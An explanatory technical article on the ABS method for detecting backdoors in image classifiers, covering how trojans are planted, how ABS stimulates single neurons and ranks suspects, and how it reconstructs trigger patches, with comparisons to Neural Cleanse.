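# Finding backdoors in image classifiers by stimulating individual neurons

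## Trojaned image classifiers and what a scanner has to work with

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS) is a method for checking whether an image classifier, a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, contains a backdoor. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a picture carries a secret mark chosen by the attacker. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) proposed in *ABS* to search for this behaviour inside the model by setting the output of one artificial neuron at a time and measuring how the label scores change.

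Backdoors are a worry because many people use classifiers that someone else trained. Training a large classifier takes a lot of data and sometimes weeks of computation, so they download a finished one from a public collection or pay a third party to train it. The user receives the model as a file of numbers and can count its mistakes on test pictures, but a well-made backdoor hardly changes that count.

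### From pixels to logits

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes (airplane, bird, deer, truck and so on), each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The classifier turns these into ten scores, one per label, and outputs the label with the highest score.

The work in between happens in layers, and each layer consists of neurons. An artificial neuron is a modest thing. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The simple function is usually the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive total as it is and replaces a negative total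 with zero. Take a neuron with weights 0.5 and −2 and a bias of 1. Inputs of 20 and 3 give 10 − 6 + 1, so the activation is 5. Raise the second input to 8 and the total falls to −5, which the ReLU cuts off at 0. For a whole layer the rule is

a′ = ReLU(W·a + b)

where a holds the activations of the layer before, W the weights and b the biases. Without the ReLU, or something like it, any stack of layers would collapse into one big weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

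Image models mostly use convolutional layers. Each neuron in these layers receives input from only a small window of the previous layer and shares its weights with the neurons that cover other windows. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) cites earlier work suggesting that the first layers respond to edges and patches of colour, which later layers combine into more complex shapes. An inner neuron may therefore roughly represent a feature such as a wing or an antler.

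The last layer outputs scores called logits, which have no fixed scale and can be negative. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities that add up to one by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of roughly 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the largest logit already identifies the model's answer, and ABS measures the logits rather than the probabilities.

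Training gradually adjusts a classifier's weights to reduce its error on a large set of labelled images. One of the CIFAR-10 models in the ABS experiments, which uses a common design called VGG, has about 39 million weights and biases, and a human inspector would learn almost nothing from reading them.

### How a classifier comes to carry a trojan

A trojaned classifier meets two conditions. It is about as accurate as a clean model on ordinary images, and it very probably returns a label the attacker chose in advance, called the target label, on any image that bears the trigger, whatever the image shows. The trigger can be a patch trigger, which is a fixed pattern of pixels stamped over part of the image, or something more diffuse, such as a photo filter. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) state the same two conditions formally in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and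 Possible Defences*. They measure the second by the attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. They exclude images of the target class because the target label is already correct for them.

Gu and colleagues distinguish a backdoor, which someone deliberately puts in a model, from the better-known adversarial example, a tiny change to an image that exploits a flaw in an honestly trained model. They trained a detector of US traffic signs with a backdoor triggered by a yellow square, then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

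They had made this backdoor by poisoning the training data. The attacker stamps the trigger on copies of some training images, gives the copies the target label, mixes them in with the clean images and trains the model as usual. The share of stamped images is the poisoning rate, and Liu and colleagues used rates of 1%, 9% and 50% for most of their own test models. The model learns the trigger as a feature of the target class, and an unusually reliable one, because every stamped image has the target label. The model's results on clean images don't reveal the backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained 90 models on handwritten digits, one for every pairing of a true digit with a false one, with a single bright pixel as the trigger. Compared with a model trained only on clean images, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell.

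The other route does not require the original training data. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) started from already trained models, including a public face recogniser. The attacker selects a few inner neurons, designs a trigger that activates them very strongly, and retrains part of the model so that those activations lead to the target label while the model otherwise behaves as before. Across five applications, this added 2.35% to the test error on average. The ABS paper calls the technique neuron hijacking.

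Of the 177 trojaned models in the ABS experiments, 174 came from poisoned data and three from neuron hijacking. This imbalance probably makes the test harder. A hijacked model is the easiest case for a method that examines neurons one at a time, because the attacker builds the backdoor around chosen neurons, whereas with poisoned data its location depends on training.

### The scanner's task

Someone scanning a newly received model must decide whether it is trojaned before using it. They have the weights, so they can run the model and read or overwrite any activation. They also have at least one clean image for each label. They do not have the training data, the trigger or a clean version of the model for comparison, and they do not know which label an attacker might have targeted.

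The limit of one image per label is realistic because, as Liu and colleagues point out, many models in public collections come with about that many. For CIFAR-10, that means 10 images, compared with 50,000 in the training set.

Some other defences have an easier task because they operate while the model is in use. They check each incoming picture for signs of a trigger and assume that the model has a backdoor. A scanner must determine whether the model has a backdoor before any attack, without access to a picture containing the trigger.

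The scanner also cannot search for the trigger by trying every possible patch. A patch that covers 6% of a CIFAR-10 image has about 61 pixels, or 183 colour values. Each value has 256 levels, so there are about 10^440 possible patches, not counting the different positions a patch could take in the image.

### Neural Cleanse and the case for looking inside

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, was the strongest existing scanner when ABS appeared, and it replaced this blind search with an optimisation. For each label in turn, it computes the smallest patch that would make the model assign that label to clean images of the other classes. A patch consists of a pattern of colours Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel and sets how far the pattern covers the original image x, so that the altered image is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ. The optimisation repeatedly makes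 small adjustments to Δ and m to reduce both the model's error in assigning the label under examination and the sum of the mask values, balancing the two so that the patch works on more than 99% of the clean images. An uninfected label needs a large patch, because the patch must overpower the rest of the image. A small patch is enough for the target label because the attacker has already built a shortcut to it. The method therefore flags any label whose patch size is abnormally far below the median. It measures this gap in units of the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a label's patch size from the median; after a standard rescaling, a label more than two deviations below the median counts as infected. All six trojaned models in the original tests scored above 3 and their clean counterparts below 2, although in one face recogniser with 1,283 labels the method also flagged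 23 uninfected ones.

Wang and colleagues considered analysing the inner neurons but decided against it. They argued that interpreting inner activations was still an open research problem, and that it would be hard to find a rule that carried over from one network to another. Liu and colleagues chose to analyse the inner neurons, largely because of the problems they saw in searches without guidance from the model's internals.

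A strong natural feature of a class can push images towards its label, just as a trigger can. One experiment used a CIFAR-10 model trojaned so that a yellow rectangle led to "airplane". Run from different random starting points, Neural Cleanse had a 60% chance of recovering something close to the rectangle and a 40% chance of producing something that looked like a wing. For "deer", which had no backdoor, it produced a shape like an antler. When the search settles on the wing, the airplane patch may not be unusually small, in which case the model passes.

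Neural Cleanse also needs many images, because each one further constrains the patch. With only ten, the optimisation can find a small patch that happens to send all ten to a label the backdoor doesn't target, and patch size then no longer separates the target label from the rest. In the ABS tests on one CIFAR-10 model type, the detection rate fell from about 67% with the full training set to about 20% with one image per label.

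Large triggers are a problem because the comparison assumes a small one. Liu and colleagues see little reason for an attacker to keep the trigger small, since nobody sees it until the attack begins. In their experiment with a VGG model on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse missed every trigger that covered more than 6% of the image. That figure is not a general limit, though. Wang and colleagues had caught two hijacked face recognisers whose triggers covered 7%, because the optimisation found much smaller patches that activated the same backdoors. For one of them, the mask values summed to about 311, while the attacker's own trigger had 3,481 pixels. Detection therefore depends on the size of the smallest patch that can activate the backdoor, which varies with both the trigger and how the attacker made the model. A photo filter is even harder to find by searching for a small fixed patch, because it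 changes pixels all over the picture, and differently in each one.

There was also some reason to expect a backdoor to leave a trace among the neurons. In the last convolutional layer of a traffic-sign model, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. But they found them by comparing pictures with and without the trigger, which a scanner cannot do, so it has to activate the suspicious neurons some other way.

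### What ABS assumes about the attacker

On the making of the backdoor, ABS allows the attacker almost anything, including full control of the training process and of the code. The restrictions concern the finished product. Each target label has one trigger, and that trigger works on images of every class. Backdoors that need several triggers in combination fall outside the threat model, as do those that act on a single class and leave the others alone. (The Post-it attack, which Gu and colleagues aimed at stop signs in particular, is strictly speaking closer to this narrower kind.)

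The search depends on the trigger working on images of every class. If one patch must make the classifier output the target label for a frog as readily as for a truck, the backdoor cannot depend much on the rest of the picture, so the search can start from any clean picture. This is why a single image per label might be enough. A backdoor confined to one class removes that advantage, because its trigger has little effect on pictures of other classes. Liu and colleagues also assume that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the model's output for the target label, and they acknowledge that more advanced attacks may break this assumption.

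Attackers have since moved beyond the threat model of ABS by generating a separate trigger for each picture. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) review these attacks in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* and judge that many tools for reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but struggle against triggers that change with the picture. ABS's threat model best fits reusable patches and simple filters that an attacker applies to any picture in the same way.

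The method takes its name from electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique in which an experimenter applies currents of varying strength to selected neurons in a living brain and observes the outward reaction, such as pleasure or aversion. ABS similarly sets one artificial neuron's activation to a series of values, without using an image to produce them, and records the resulting logits.

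## Stimulating one neuron at a time and ranking the suspects

ABS first runs the model on one clean image and stores the activation of every inner neuron. Then it picks one neuron, α, and overwrites its activation with a chosen value x. It keeps the stored activations of the other neurons in that layer and recomputes only the later layers. Repeating this for many values of x gives a curve for each label of the label's logit as a function of α's activation. Liu and colleagues call this curve the neuron stimulation function, or NSF, and write it Zᵢ(x) for label i.

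Each NSF is specific to one neuron, one label and one image. A different image gives the other neurons different stored activations, which changes the curve. In a CIFAR-10 scan with ten images and ten labels, each inner neuron therefore has a hundred curves.

If the model has a backdoor, some of these curves should look unusual. Liu and colleagues reason that the model has learned the trigger as a feature of the target label, so one or more inner neurons, which they call compromised neurons, most likely represent it. When the activations of these neurons fall within a certain range, they should dominate the model's decision. The target label's logit should therefore rise sharply somewhere along a compromised neuron's NSF, whichever clean image the scan started from, and the other labels' logits often fall at the same time.

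### Why the curve consists of straight pieces

Suppose that α and one other neuron, β, feed a neuron γ in the next layer. The activation of γ is

γ(x) = ReLU(w·x + u·v + b)

where w and u are the weights from α and β, v is the stored activation of β, and b is the bias. Only x varies, so the last two terms add up to a constant c, and γ(x) = ReLU(w·x + c). If w is positive, this function is zero up to x = −c/w and a rising straight line from there on. If w is negative, it is a falling line that reaches zero at the same point and stays there. Either way the graph has one corner, which Liu and colleagues call a turn point.

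In the layer after that, each neuron receives a weighted sum of these bent lines. Between two neighbouring turn points every line in the sum is straight, so the sum is too. The ReLU then replaces any negative stretch with zero, which adds a corner wherever the sum crosses zero. There is no jump at the corner, because the sum is zero there. The same argument holds for each further layer up to the logits, which are weighted sums without a ReLU and so add no corners. Every NSF is therefore continuous and made up of straight pieces, and its turn points are values of x at which some later neuron switches on or off.

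Convolutional layers also compute weighted sums, so the argument applies to them too. The same is true of the add layers in a ResNet, a common design in which some layers add earlier activations to later ones. Liu and colleagues treat pooling layers, which shrink a grid of activations by summarising small windows of it, as convolutions with fixed weights. This is correct for average pooling. Max pooling, which takes the largest value in each window, is not a weighted sum, but the larger of p and q equals p + ReLU(q − p), so it also adds corners but no jumps.

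### A worked example

Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented model that has two labels, airplane and car, and two neurons, α and β, in one of its inner layers. A clean picture gives α an activation of 20 and β an activation of 0, and the logit for car is 0.1. The trigger drives α to 70, and the logit for car rises to 1.2. The following NSF has these values:

Z(x) = 0.1 + 0.0275·ReLU(x − 30) − 0.055·ReLU(x − 70)

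Two neurons in the next layer are enough to produce it. One activates when α passes 30 and raises the car logit, and the other activates when α passes 70 and lowers that logit twice as strongly.

At the observed activation of 20 both are off, so the curve is at 0.1. From 30 the curve climbs, and at 70 it reaches 0.1 + 0.0275 × 40 = 1.2. Beyond 70 the slope is 0.0275 − 0.055 = −0.0275, so the curve falls as fast as it rose. It returns to 0.1 at x = 110 and keeps falling. The scanner finds the peak at 70 by trying different values of x, even though it has no picture containing the trigger.

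The other neuron, β, affects the curve through the constants. Suppose β feeds both later neurons with a weight of 1 and another picture gives it an activation of 10. The corners then move to 20 and 60, and the peak moves to 60, still at a height of 1.2. If β instead feeds only the first of the two, with a weight of −4, both corners end up at 70 and the peak disappears.

This sensitivity to other neurons should separate ordinary neurons from compromised ones. Liu and colleagues plot a label's logit as a surface over the activations of two neurons, α and β. Before the attack, the surface has a hill that is high only where both activations are in the right range. After the attack, it has a sharp ridge where α is near 70, running across all values of β. Sweeping α alone therefore crosses the ridge whatever the value of β.

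### The cost of an exact answer

The turn points determine an NSF completely, so an algorithm can compute the curve exactly by finding them layer by layer and joining them with straight lines. But their number can grow exponentially with depth. With N neurons per layer, the first layer after α adds at most N turn points, one per neuron, which divide the range of x into at most N + 1 stretches. Each neuron in the next layer can add one more in each stretch, giving up to N(N + 1) new ones, or roughly N². After k layers, the worst case is on the order of N^k, written O(N^k). With 100 neurons per layer, three layers allow about a million turn points and six layers about a trillion, for one neuron and one image.

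Real networks have far fewer turn points than that, but the exact algorithm still took Liu and colleagues hours on a complex model such as a ResNet, so they replaced it with sampling.

### Sampling the curve

To sample an NSF, ABS sets α to a series of values, runs the later layers for each one and reads the logits. The number of runs is the number of neurons times the number of images times the number of values. With 5,000 inner neurons, ten images and 20 values per curve, ABS needs a million partial runs. That is a lot, but the number of runs doesn't grow exponentially with depth. Sampling makes sense because an NSF is continuous, so a sampled value is a fair guide to nearby values.

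ABS first has to set the range of activation values to test. A ReLU activation is never negative, so the range starts at zero. It has no natural upper limit, but past the last turn point all the labels' curves are straight lines. ABS starts at the observed activation and searches in both directions. Going up, it takes exponentially larger steps once the slopes of all the curves have stayed the same over several consecutive samples, and it stops if the slopes still don't change. Going down, it checks a fixed number of evenly spaced values towards zero.

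The growing steps help keep the scan from stopping too early. In the car example, a scan that starts at 20 and moves in steps of 2 finds a flat line at 22, 24, 26 and 28 because the rise hasn't begun yet. Steps of 4, 8, 16 and 32 then take it to 32, 40, 56 and 88, where the line is no longer flat. The scan could still miss a narrow peak far out if the peak falls between two large steps.

ABS also adjusts how densely it samples by comparing neighbouring samples in threes. If three samples on any label's curve are not in line, there must be a turn point between them, so ABS takes more samples in that stretch. It tolerates small deviations to save computation. In the car example, values of 50, 65 and 80 give logits of 0.65, 1.06 and 0.93. These points are clearly not in line, so ABS takes more samples to close in on the peak at 70.

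Even when three samples lie on a line, the curve between them may not be straight. Suppose that the airplane logit is flat except for a sharp peak between 62 and 68, and that ABS samples it at 50, 60, 70 and 80. All four samples fall on the flat part, so ABS misses the peak. But the later neurons that cause the peak usually feed the other labels too, so the car logit may well dip there. Liu and colleagues therefore use different sampling points for different labels. If ABS samples the car logit at 55, 65 and 75, the middle sample falls in the dip, and the additional samples ABS then takes reveal the airplane peak as well. One run of the model returns the logits of all labels, so an implementation could get the same protection by checking every label at every point. Both methods would still miss a peak between 61 and 64, because neither samples the model there.

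A much coarser scan may be enough for broad peaks. TrojanVision is a software library that includes its own version of ABS, and its documentation page *model_inspection* lists a setting called n_samples with a default of 5. If this is the number of values per curve, as the name suggests, a range from 0 to 100 might be sampled at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. In the car example, the highest value at these points is 1.06, at 75, which is not far below the true peak of 1.2, but the same samples would miss the narrow airplane peak.

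### Curves that keep rising

The car curve has a peak because its last piece slopes down. Without the second ReLU term, Z(x) would be 0.1 + 0.0275·ReLU(x − 30), which is 1.2 at x = 70, about 4.8 at x = 200 and about 26.8 at x = 1,000. A function that keeps rising like this has no maximum, so the highest sampled value depends mostly on where the sampling stopped.

This happens with any neuron in the last hidden layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so a neuron's NSF for each label is a straight line whose slope is the weight w between the neuron and the label. If w is positive, the highest sample is at the upper end of the range, xₘₐₓ, and the rise above the original logit is w·(xₘₐₓ − v), where v is now the neuron's own observed activation. Doubling the range roughly doubles this rise. Neurons in earlier layers can have the same problem, since the last piece of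 a curve in a ReLU network doesn't have to slope down.

The stopping rule of ABS makes the sampled range finite, but the end of that range depends on the position of the last turn point and the size of the enlarged steps, and neither has much to do with the activations a picture could cause. When ABS compares two neurons with rising curves, it may partly be comparing how far it sampled each one. An attacker can't use a high logit that appears only at activations far beyond what a picture can produce, so a more meaningful limit would be some multiple of the largest activation that the neuron, or its layer, reaches on clean images.

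### One position or a whole channel

A neuron in a convolutional layer can be defined in more than one way. The layer outputs a stack of grids called channels, and every position within a channel uses the same weights. Liu and colleagues count each position in each channel as a separate neuron, so a layer with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid has 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 neurons, rather than the 64 it would have if each channel counted as one.

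Raising the activation at a single position imitates a local feature, like one caused by a small patch. Raising it across an entire channel imitates a feature that appears everywhere in the picture, which is closer to the effect of a photo filter and which no small patch could cause.

Stimulating one position also tends to affect the logits less than stimulating the whole channel, because many networks average each channel over its grid shortly before the logits. On an 8 by 8 grid, raising one position by 64 changes the average as much as raising all 64 positions by 1. A scan of single positions may therefore need a much wider range of x to find the same peak, and it has many more curves to sample. Scanning by channel takes less compute, but it puts the layer into a state that a patch backdoor may never produce.

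Liu published PyTorch and Keras versions of the code for the method; both are widely used neural network libraries. The Keras version works only on CIFAR-10 models and requires each activation function to be its own layer, separate from the convolution or weighted sum that feeds it. A helper script shows how to split layers that combine the two. The split probably gives the code direct access to the value after the ReLU, which is the x in an NSF.

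### What depends on the ReLU

Turn points exist because the ReLU has a corner, but the NSF can be defined without one. In a network with a smooth activation function, such as the sigmoid, which bends gradually from 0 to 1, Zᵢ(x) is still a continuous curve and its highest value is still meaningful. But the exact algorithm no longer applies, because there are no straight pieces to join. The sampling rules also become less reliable, since three samples are almost never exactly in line and the slope does not become constant at any definite point. If the activation function can go negative, the lower limit of zero has to change. The tolerance for small deviations would probably solve some of these problems.

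Spiking neural networks are a harder case. At each time step, a neuron outputs either 1 (a spike) or 0 (no spike). *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual model, in which each neuron has an internal value, the membrane potential, that builds up with input and leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and the potential resets.

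Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1, resets to 0 after a spike, and moves its potential halfway towards the input at each step. A constant input of 1.5 brings the potential to 0.75 and then 1.125, and an input of 1.9 brings it to 0.95 and then 1.425, so in both cases the neuron spikes at every second step. With an input of 2, it spikes at every step. The spike rate therefore stays at one half over a range of inputs and then jumps to one. A curve built from such neurons can also jump, so it may lack the continuity that justified sampling.

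In *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), Abad, Ersoy and colleagues tried ABS on spiking networks, adapting it to recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness over time. They tested it only on triggers that stay in one place, because ABS does not cover triggers that move or differ from input to input. On all their datasets, ABS flagged a clean model as trojaned and named the wrong target label in a trojaned one. They suggested that one possible explanation is that spiking networks lack ReLU turn points.

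In their review of earlier defences, Li and colleagues put this more firmly, saying that the lack of turn points causes many false positives. But when they tested their version of ABS on ten clean models and 30 trojaned ones for each of three datasets, it declared all 120 clean. It found many suspicious neurons but no trigger that confirmed a backdoor. When they left out the trigger step and counted any suspicious neuron as an alarm, it flagged four of the ten clean models on two of the datasets and none on the third. It identified the correct target label in only 3 of the 90 trojaned models.

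These results are weak evidence about the ReLU. Li and colleagues tested a version of ABS that searches for an input that makes each neuron in the last layer spike as often as possible. It doesn't overwrite activations, so it never traces an NSF. They suspect that the trigger search failed because it has far more possibilities to cover when the inputs are recordings over time. Abad and colleagues did stimulate neurons, but their networks differed from ordinary image classifiers in their inputs and outputs as well as in their activation function. A better test would train the same ordinary classifier once with the ReLU and once with a smooth function, and run ABS on both.

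### From curves to a shortlist

ABS uses the curves to narrow thousands of neurons to a few candidates. It first computes each NSF's elevation, which is the curve's peak minus the label's logit on the unmodified image. In the car example, the elevation is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. If the samples include the observed activation, the elevation is never negative, because the curve passes through the original logit there. It is zero for a label whose logit the neuron can only lower.

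The ranking procedure, Algorithm 1 in the ABS paper, goes through every neuron and, for each one, every label and every clean image. It skips images that already have the label in question, since a backdoor has nothing to change in them. For neuron n and label i it then takes the smallest elevation over the remaining images m:

E(n, i) = minₘ [ peak of Zᵢ for n and m − logit of i on m ]

Finally it sorts the labels by this value and gives the neuron a score equal to the gap between the first and the second:

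score(n) = E(n, best label) − E(n, second-best label)

The neuron with the highest score is the most likely candidate.

Three hypothetical neurons show why the procedure needs both the minimum and the gap. Each raises "airplane" more than any other label, and the scanner has pictures of a frog, a truck and a ship.

| Neuron | Elevation of airplane on frog | On truck | On ship | Minimum for airplane | Minimum for second-best label | Score |
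|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Q | 12 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| R | 6 | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Q raises the airplane logit by 12 on the frog but hardly at all on the truck, so its effect depends on what else is in the picture. A trigger that works on every picture needs a neuron with a strong effect on all of them. Neurons are therefore ranked by their lowest elevation across the pictures, which removes Q, even though it would be the main suspect by highest single elevation.

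Ranking by the minimum alone would put P first, with 8, but P also raises another label by at least 7 on every picture. If that label is "bird", the neuron may respond to something that birds and airplanes share, such as a background of open sky. Ranking by the gap instead removes P and leaves R, which has the lowest peak of the three but is the only one that raises a single label on every picture.

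Liu and colleagues show examples of both kinds of ordinary neuron. In a Network in Network model trained on CIFAR-10, an ordinary neuron and a compromised one both raised label 0, but the ordinary one also raised label 7 by a similar amount. In the usual CIFAR-10 numbering these labels are airplane and horse, so the feature that two labels share can be hard to guess. Another ordinary neuron raised one label strongly on one image but only slightly on another, and taking the minimum across images keeps the smaller value.

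With one image per label, the minimum for a CIFAR-10 label covers nine images. Adding images can only lower it, and should lower it more for ordinary neurons than for compromised ones. Liu supplies a set of 50 CIFAR-10 images with the code, as well as the basic set of ten, and notes that using more images can make the results more stable. The drawback of a minimum is that it depends on one value, so if ABS misses a sharp peak on one of the nine images, the label's elevation falls sharply and a compromised neuron can drop out of the ranking.

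The criterion that Liu and colleagues state in words also differs slightly from their procedure. The stated criterion requires a candidate to raise one label above the others when its activation is within a specific range. Algorithm 1 takes the highest point of each curve separately, without checking that these points are at similar values of x. Suppose a neuron raises "bird" by 5 at an activation of 15, as part of its normal work, and a backdoor also uses it to raise "airplane" by 6 at 70. Its score is 1, the same as P's, even if "airplane" is the only label it raises at 70. Comparing the labels at each value of x would have kept this neuron on the list.

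A high score also does not mean that the model would predict the label. A logit that rises by 6 from −10 reaches only −4, still far below another label's logit of 5. Algorithm 1 has no threshold for calling a neuron compromised, so it can produce a top-ranked neuron for a clean model as well as for a trojaned one.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues kept the ten highest-scoring neurons of each model and tried to reconstruct a trigger from each one. (TrojanVision's top_n_neurons setting defaults to 20.) ABS can overwrite a single activation directly, but an attacker can change only the picture. Changing an ordinary neuron's activation alone in this way often fails because of confounding, meaning that other neurons depend on the same parts of the picture and change along with it.

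## Reconstructing a patch trigger from a suspect neuron

A suspicious curve does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because stimulation may have put the layer in a state that no picture can produce. ABS therefore searches for a patch that raises the candidate neuron's activation on real pictures, then measures the share of clean test pictures that the model assigns to one label when the patch is added. Liu and colleagues call this share REASR, the attack success rate of the reverse-engineered trigger.

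### Confounding

An ordinary neuron can look suspicious because of confounding, which means that a picture can't change one neuron's activation without changing others. Suppose that two neurons in a layer, α and β, both respond to the brightness p of the same region of the picture, with α = 2p and β = p, and that the logit for "car" is α − 2β. A picture with p = 10 gives activations of 20 and 10 and a logit of 0. Stimulation sets α to 70 and keeps β at 10, which raises the logit to 50, so α looks like a strong candidate. But a picture bright enough to raise α to 70 also raises β to 35, and the logit stays at 0 because the two neurons' contributions cancel out at every brightness.

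Now let α also respond to a trigger, so that α = 2p + 5t, where t is the strength of the trigger pattern in the picture. With p = 10 and t = 10, α is 70, β is still 10 and the logit is 50. On a clean picture, α has the same NSF whether or not it responds to the trigger, so stimulation can't distinguish the two cases, but trying to produce the activation by changing pixels can.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary neurons in a well-trained model are usually heavily confounded, and that a compromised neuron is much less so because its trigger works on any picture. This is plausible but incomplete, because although such a trigger needs a neuron whose effect hardly depends on the rest of the layer, the trigger's pixels may also change other neurons' activations.

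Liu and colleagues give an example from a trojaned model for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One ordinary neuron and one compromised neuron had similar curves, so both were candidates. They then ran the model on all the inputs, including those with the trigger. The ordinary neuron's highest activation was 1.8, on a clean digit, and its curve does not rise at that value. Its peak therefore lay at activations that no digit in the collection produced. The compromised neuron reached 10.4 on a digit with the trigger.

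A scanner can't repeat this check because it has no pictures with the trigger. The example also doesn't quite show confounding, since it gives the range of each neuron's activation but not how the other neurons changed. The maximum of 1.8 comes from one collection of digits, so an unusual pattern of pixels might activate the ordinary neuron more strongly, and ABS has to search for such a pattern.

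### What the search minimises

As Tao (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, points out, ABS and most other methods of this kind build on the way Neural Cleanse splits a trigger into a pattern and a mask. Algorithm 2 in the ABS paper stamps a patch on a picture x with the same formula:

x′ = x·(1 − mask) + trigger·mask

Liu and colleagues describe the mask as zeros and ones, but their search changes it in small steps, so it must also take values in between.

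The search adjusts the trigger and the mask to make this cost as low as possible:

cost = w₁·f₂ − w₂·f₁ + w₃·sum(mask)

Here f₁ is the candidate neuron's activation on the stamped picture, f₂ is the change in the activations of all the other neurons in its layer, and the w's are fixed weights. (The full formula has a fourth term, which matters for triggers that are image transformations.) No term refers to a label. ABS looks for a patch that excites a neuron and uses the neuron's curve to link the patch to a label, whereas Neural Cleanse starts with a label and looks for a patch that produces it.

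The f₁ term has a minus sign, so a higher activation lowers the cost. Without it, the cost would be lowest with no patch at all. But nothing in Algorithm 2 stops the activation at the peak of the curve. In the earlier car example, the logit peaks when α is 70 and is back at its original value when α is 110. A search that could push α that far would overshoot the activation it needs. This may rarely matter in practice, because training has fitted the model to the activations that the real trigger causes.

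The f₂ term keeps the layer close to the state that stimulation tested. Suppose the candidate and fifty other neurons all respond to bright yellow. A large yellow patch would raise the candidate's activation, but it would also raise the other fifty, so the curve wouldn't predict the result. The f₂ term steers the search toward a shape or shade that excites the candidate and few of the others. If no such pattern exists, the patch must either excite the candidate less or disturb the other neurons more, and it will probably fail on real pictures. That is the desired outcome for an ordinary neuron, but f₂ also penalises a real trigger that changes several neurons together.

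The pseudocode for f₂ subtracts the old activations from the new ones without taking absolute values. If implemented as written, it would reward a patch for lowering activations in the rest of the layer. The stated aim is to keep the changes small, so a working version would need to use the size of each change.

The mask term keeps the patch small. Without it, the search could cover most of a frog image with a picture of an airplane, and "airplane" would then be the correct classification.

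### The size limit

When the mask values add up to more than a set maximum, Algorithm 2 adds a second penalty to the loss, equal to a large multiple of their sum. This in effect replaces w₃ with a much bigger weight until the patch is back under the limit. Liu and colleagues set the limit at 6% of the picture in nearly all their experiments.

They count independence from trigger size among the advantages of ABS, but their own test of the limit qualifies this. They trojaned CIFAR-10 models with triggers that covered between 2% and 25% of the picture and scanned them with different limits. These are some of the REASR scores:

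| Limit on the patch | Trigger covers 6% | 10% | 14% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 23% | 13% | 25% |
| 6% | 100% | 100% | 33% | 40% |
| 14% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 75% |
| 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

REASR was at least 85% whenever the limit was at least as large as the trigger. A smaller limit was sometimes enough, as with the 10% trigger and the 6% limit, presumably because part of the trigger activated the backdoor. So ABS can find large triggers, but only if the user sets a large enough limit. Always setting it at 25% could cause false alarms on clean models, because a bigger patch has more room for a wing or an antler. The test covered only trojaned models, so it didn't measure this risk.

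People who use other code may miss larger triggers if they keep its default size limit. TrojanVision has a setting called max_troj_size with a default of 16. If it counts pixels, this is 1.6% of a CIFAR-10 picture, and in the table even a 2% limit finds almost nothing at trigger sizes of 6% and above.

### How the patch takes shape

The search uses gradient descent, the method that also trains the classifier, but keeps the classifier's weights fixed. In each round, it calculates how fast the loss changes with each trigger colour and mask value, then adjusts them all slightly to lower the loss. The number of rounds is fixed, and TrojanVision's default is 1,000.

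For a single pixel, let x be the original brightness, t the trigger's brightness, m the mask value, and g the rate at which the activation terms of the cost change with the brightness of the stamped picture. The stamping formula then gives the rates

- for the trigger: g·m
- for the mask: g·(t − x) + w₃

The trigger's colour therefore changes quickly where the mask value is high and hardly at all where it is low. The mask value grows only where the trigger's colour helps by more than w₃, the penalty for covering the pixel.

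Liu and colleagues usually start with a random mask and with the trigger equal to the input picture. Suppose that x and t are both 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, m is 0.5, g is −4 (so a brighter pixel lowers the cost), w₃ is 1 and each step is 0.05 times the rate. Step by step:

| | t | m |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| After step 1 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| After step 2 | 0.390 | 0.420 |
| After step 3 | 0.474 | 0.408 |
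| After step 4 | 0.556 | 0.413 |

The mask shrinks at first because the trigger pixel is so similar to the original that its benefit is smaller than the penalty on mask size. Once t is more than 0.25 above x, the benefit exceeds the penalty and the mask begins to grow. A pixel with no influence on the layer has g = 0, so its mask value falls by 0.05 at every step and reaches zero after ten. In this way, a patch emerges from random noise. If the total mask exceeds the limit and the penalty rises from 1 to 10, the whole mask shrinks again, because even a completely white pixel has a benefit of only 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. In a real network, g changes at every step because each ReLU that switches on or off changes the effect of a pixel.

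The reconstructed patches closely resembled the real triggers, though some were in a different part of the image. Liu and colleagues found that these models responded to the trigger wherever it was, so the patch's position depended only on the starting values.

### How much the weights matter

To check whether the choice of weights affected the results, Liu and colleagues rescanned their trojaned Network in Network models, varying the weight on f₁ from 0.000001 to 0.01 and the weight on mask size from 0.5 to 5,000. The average REASR was 98% at every setting.

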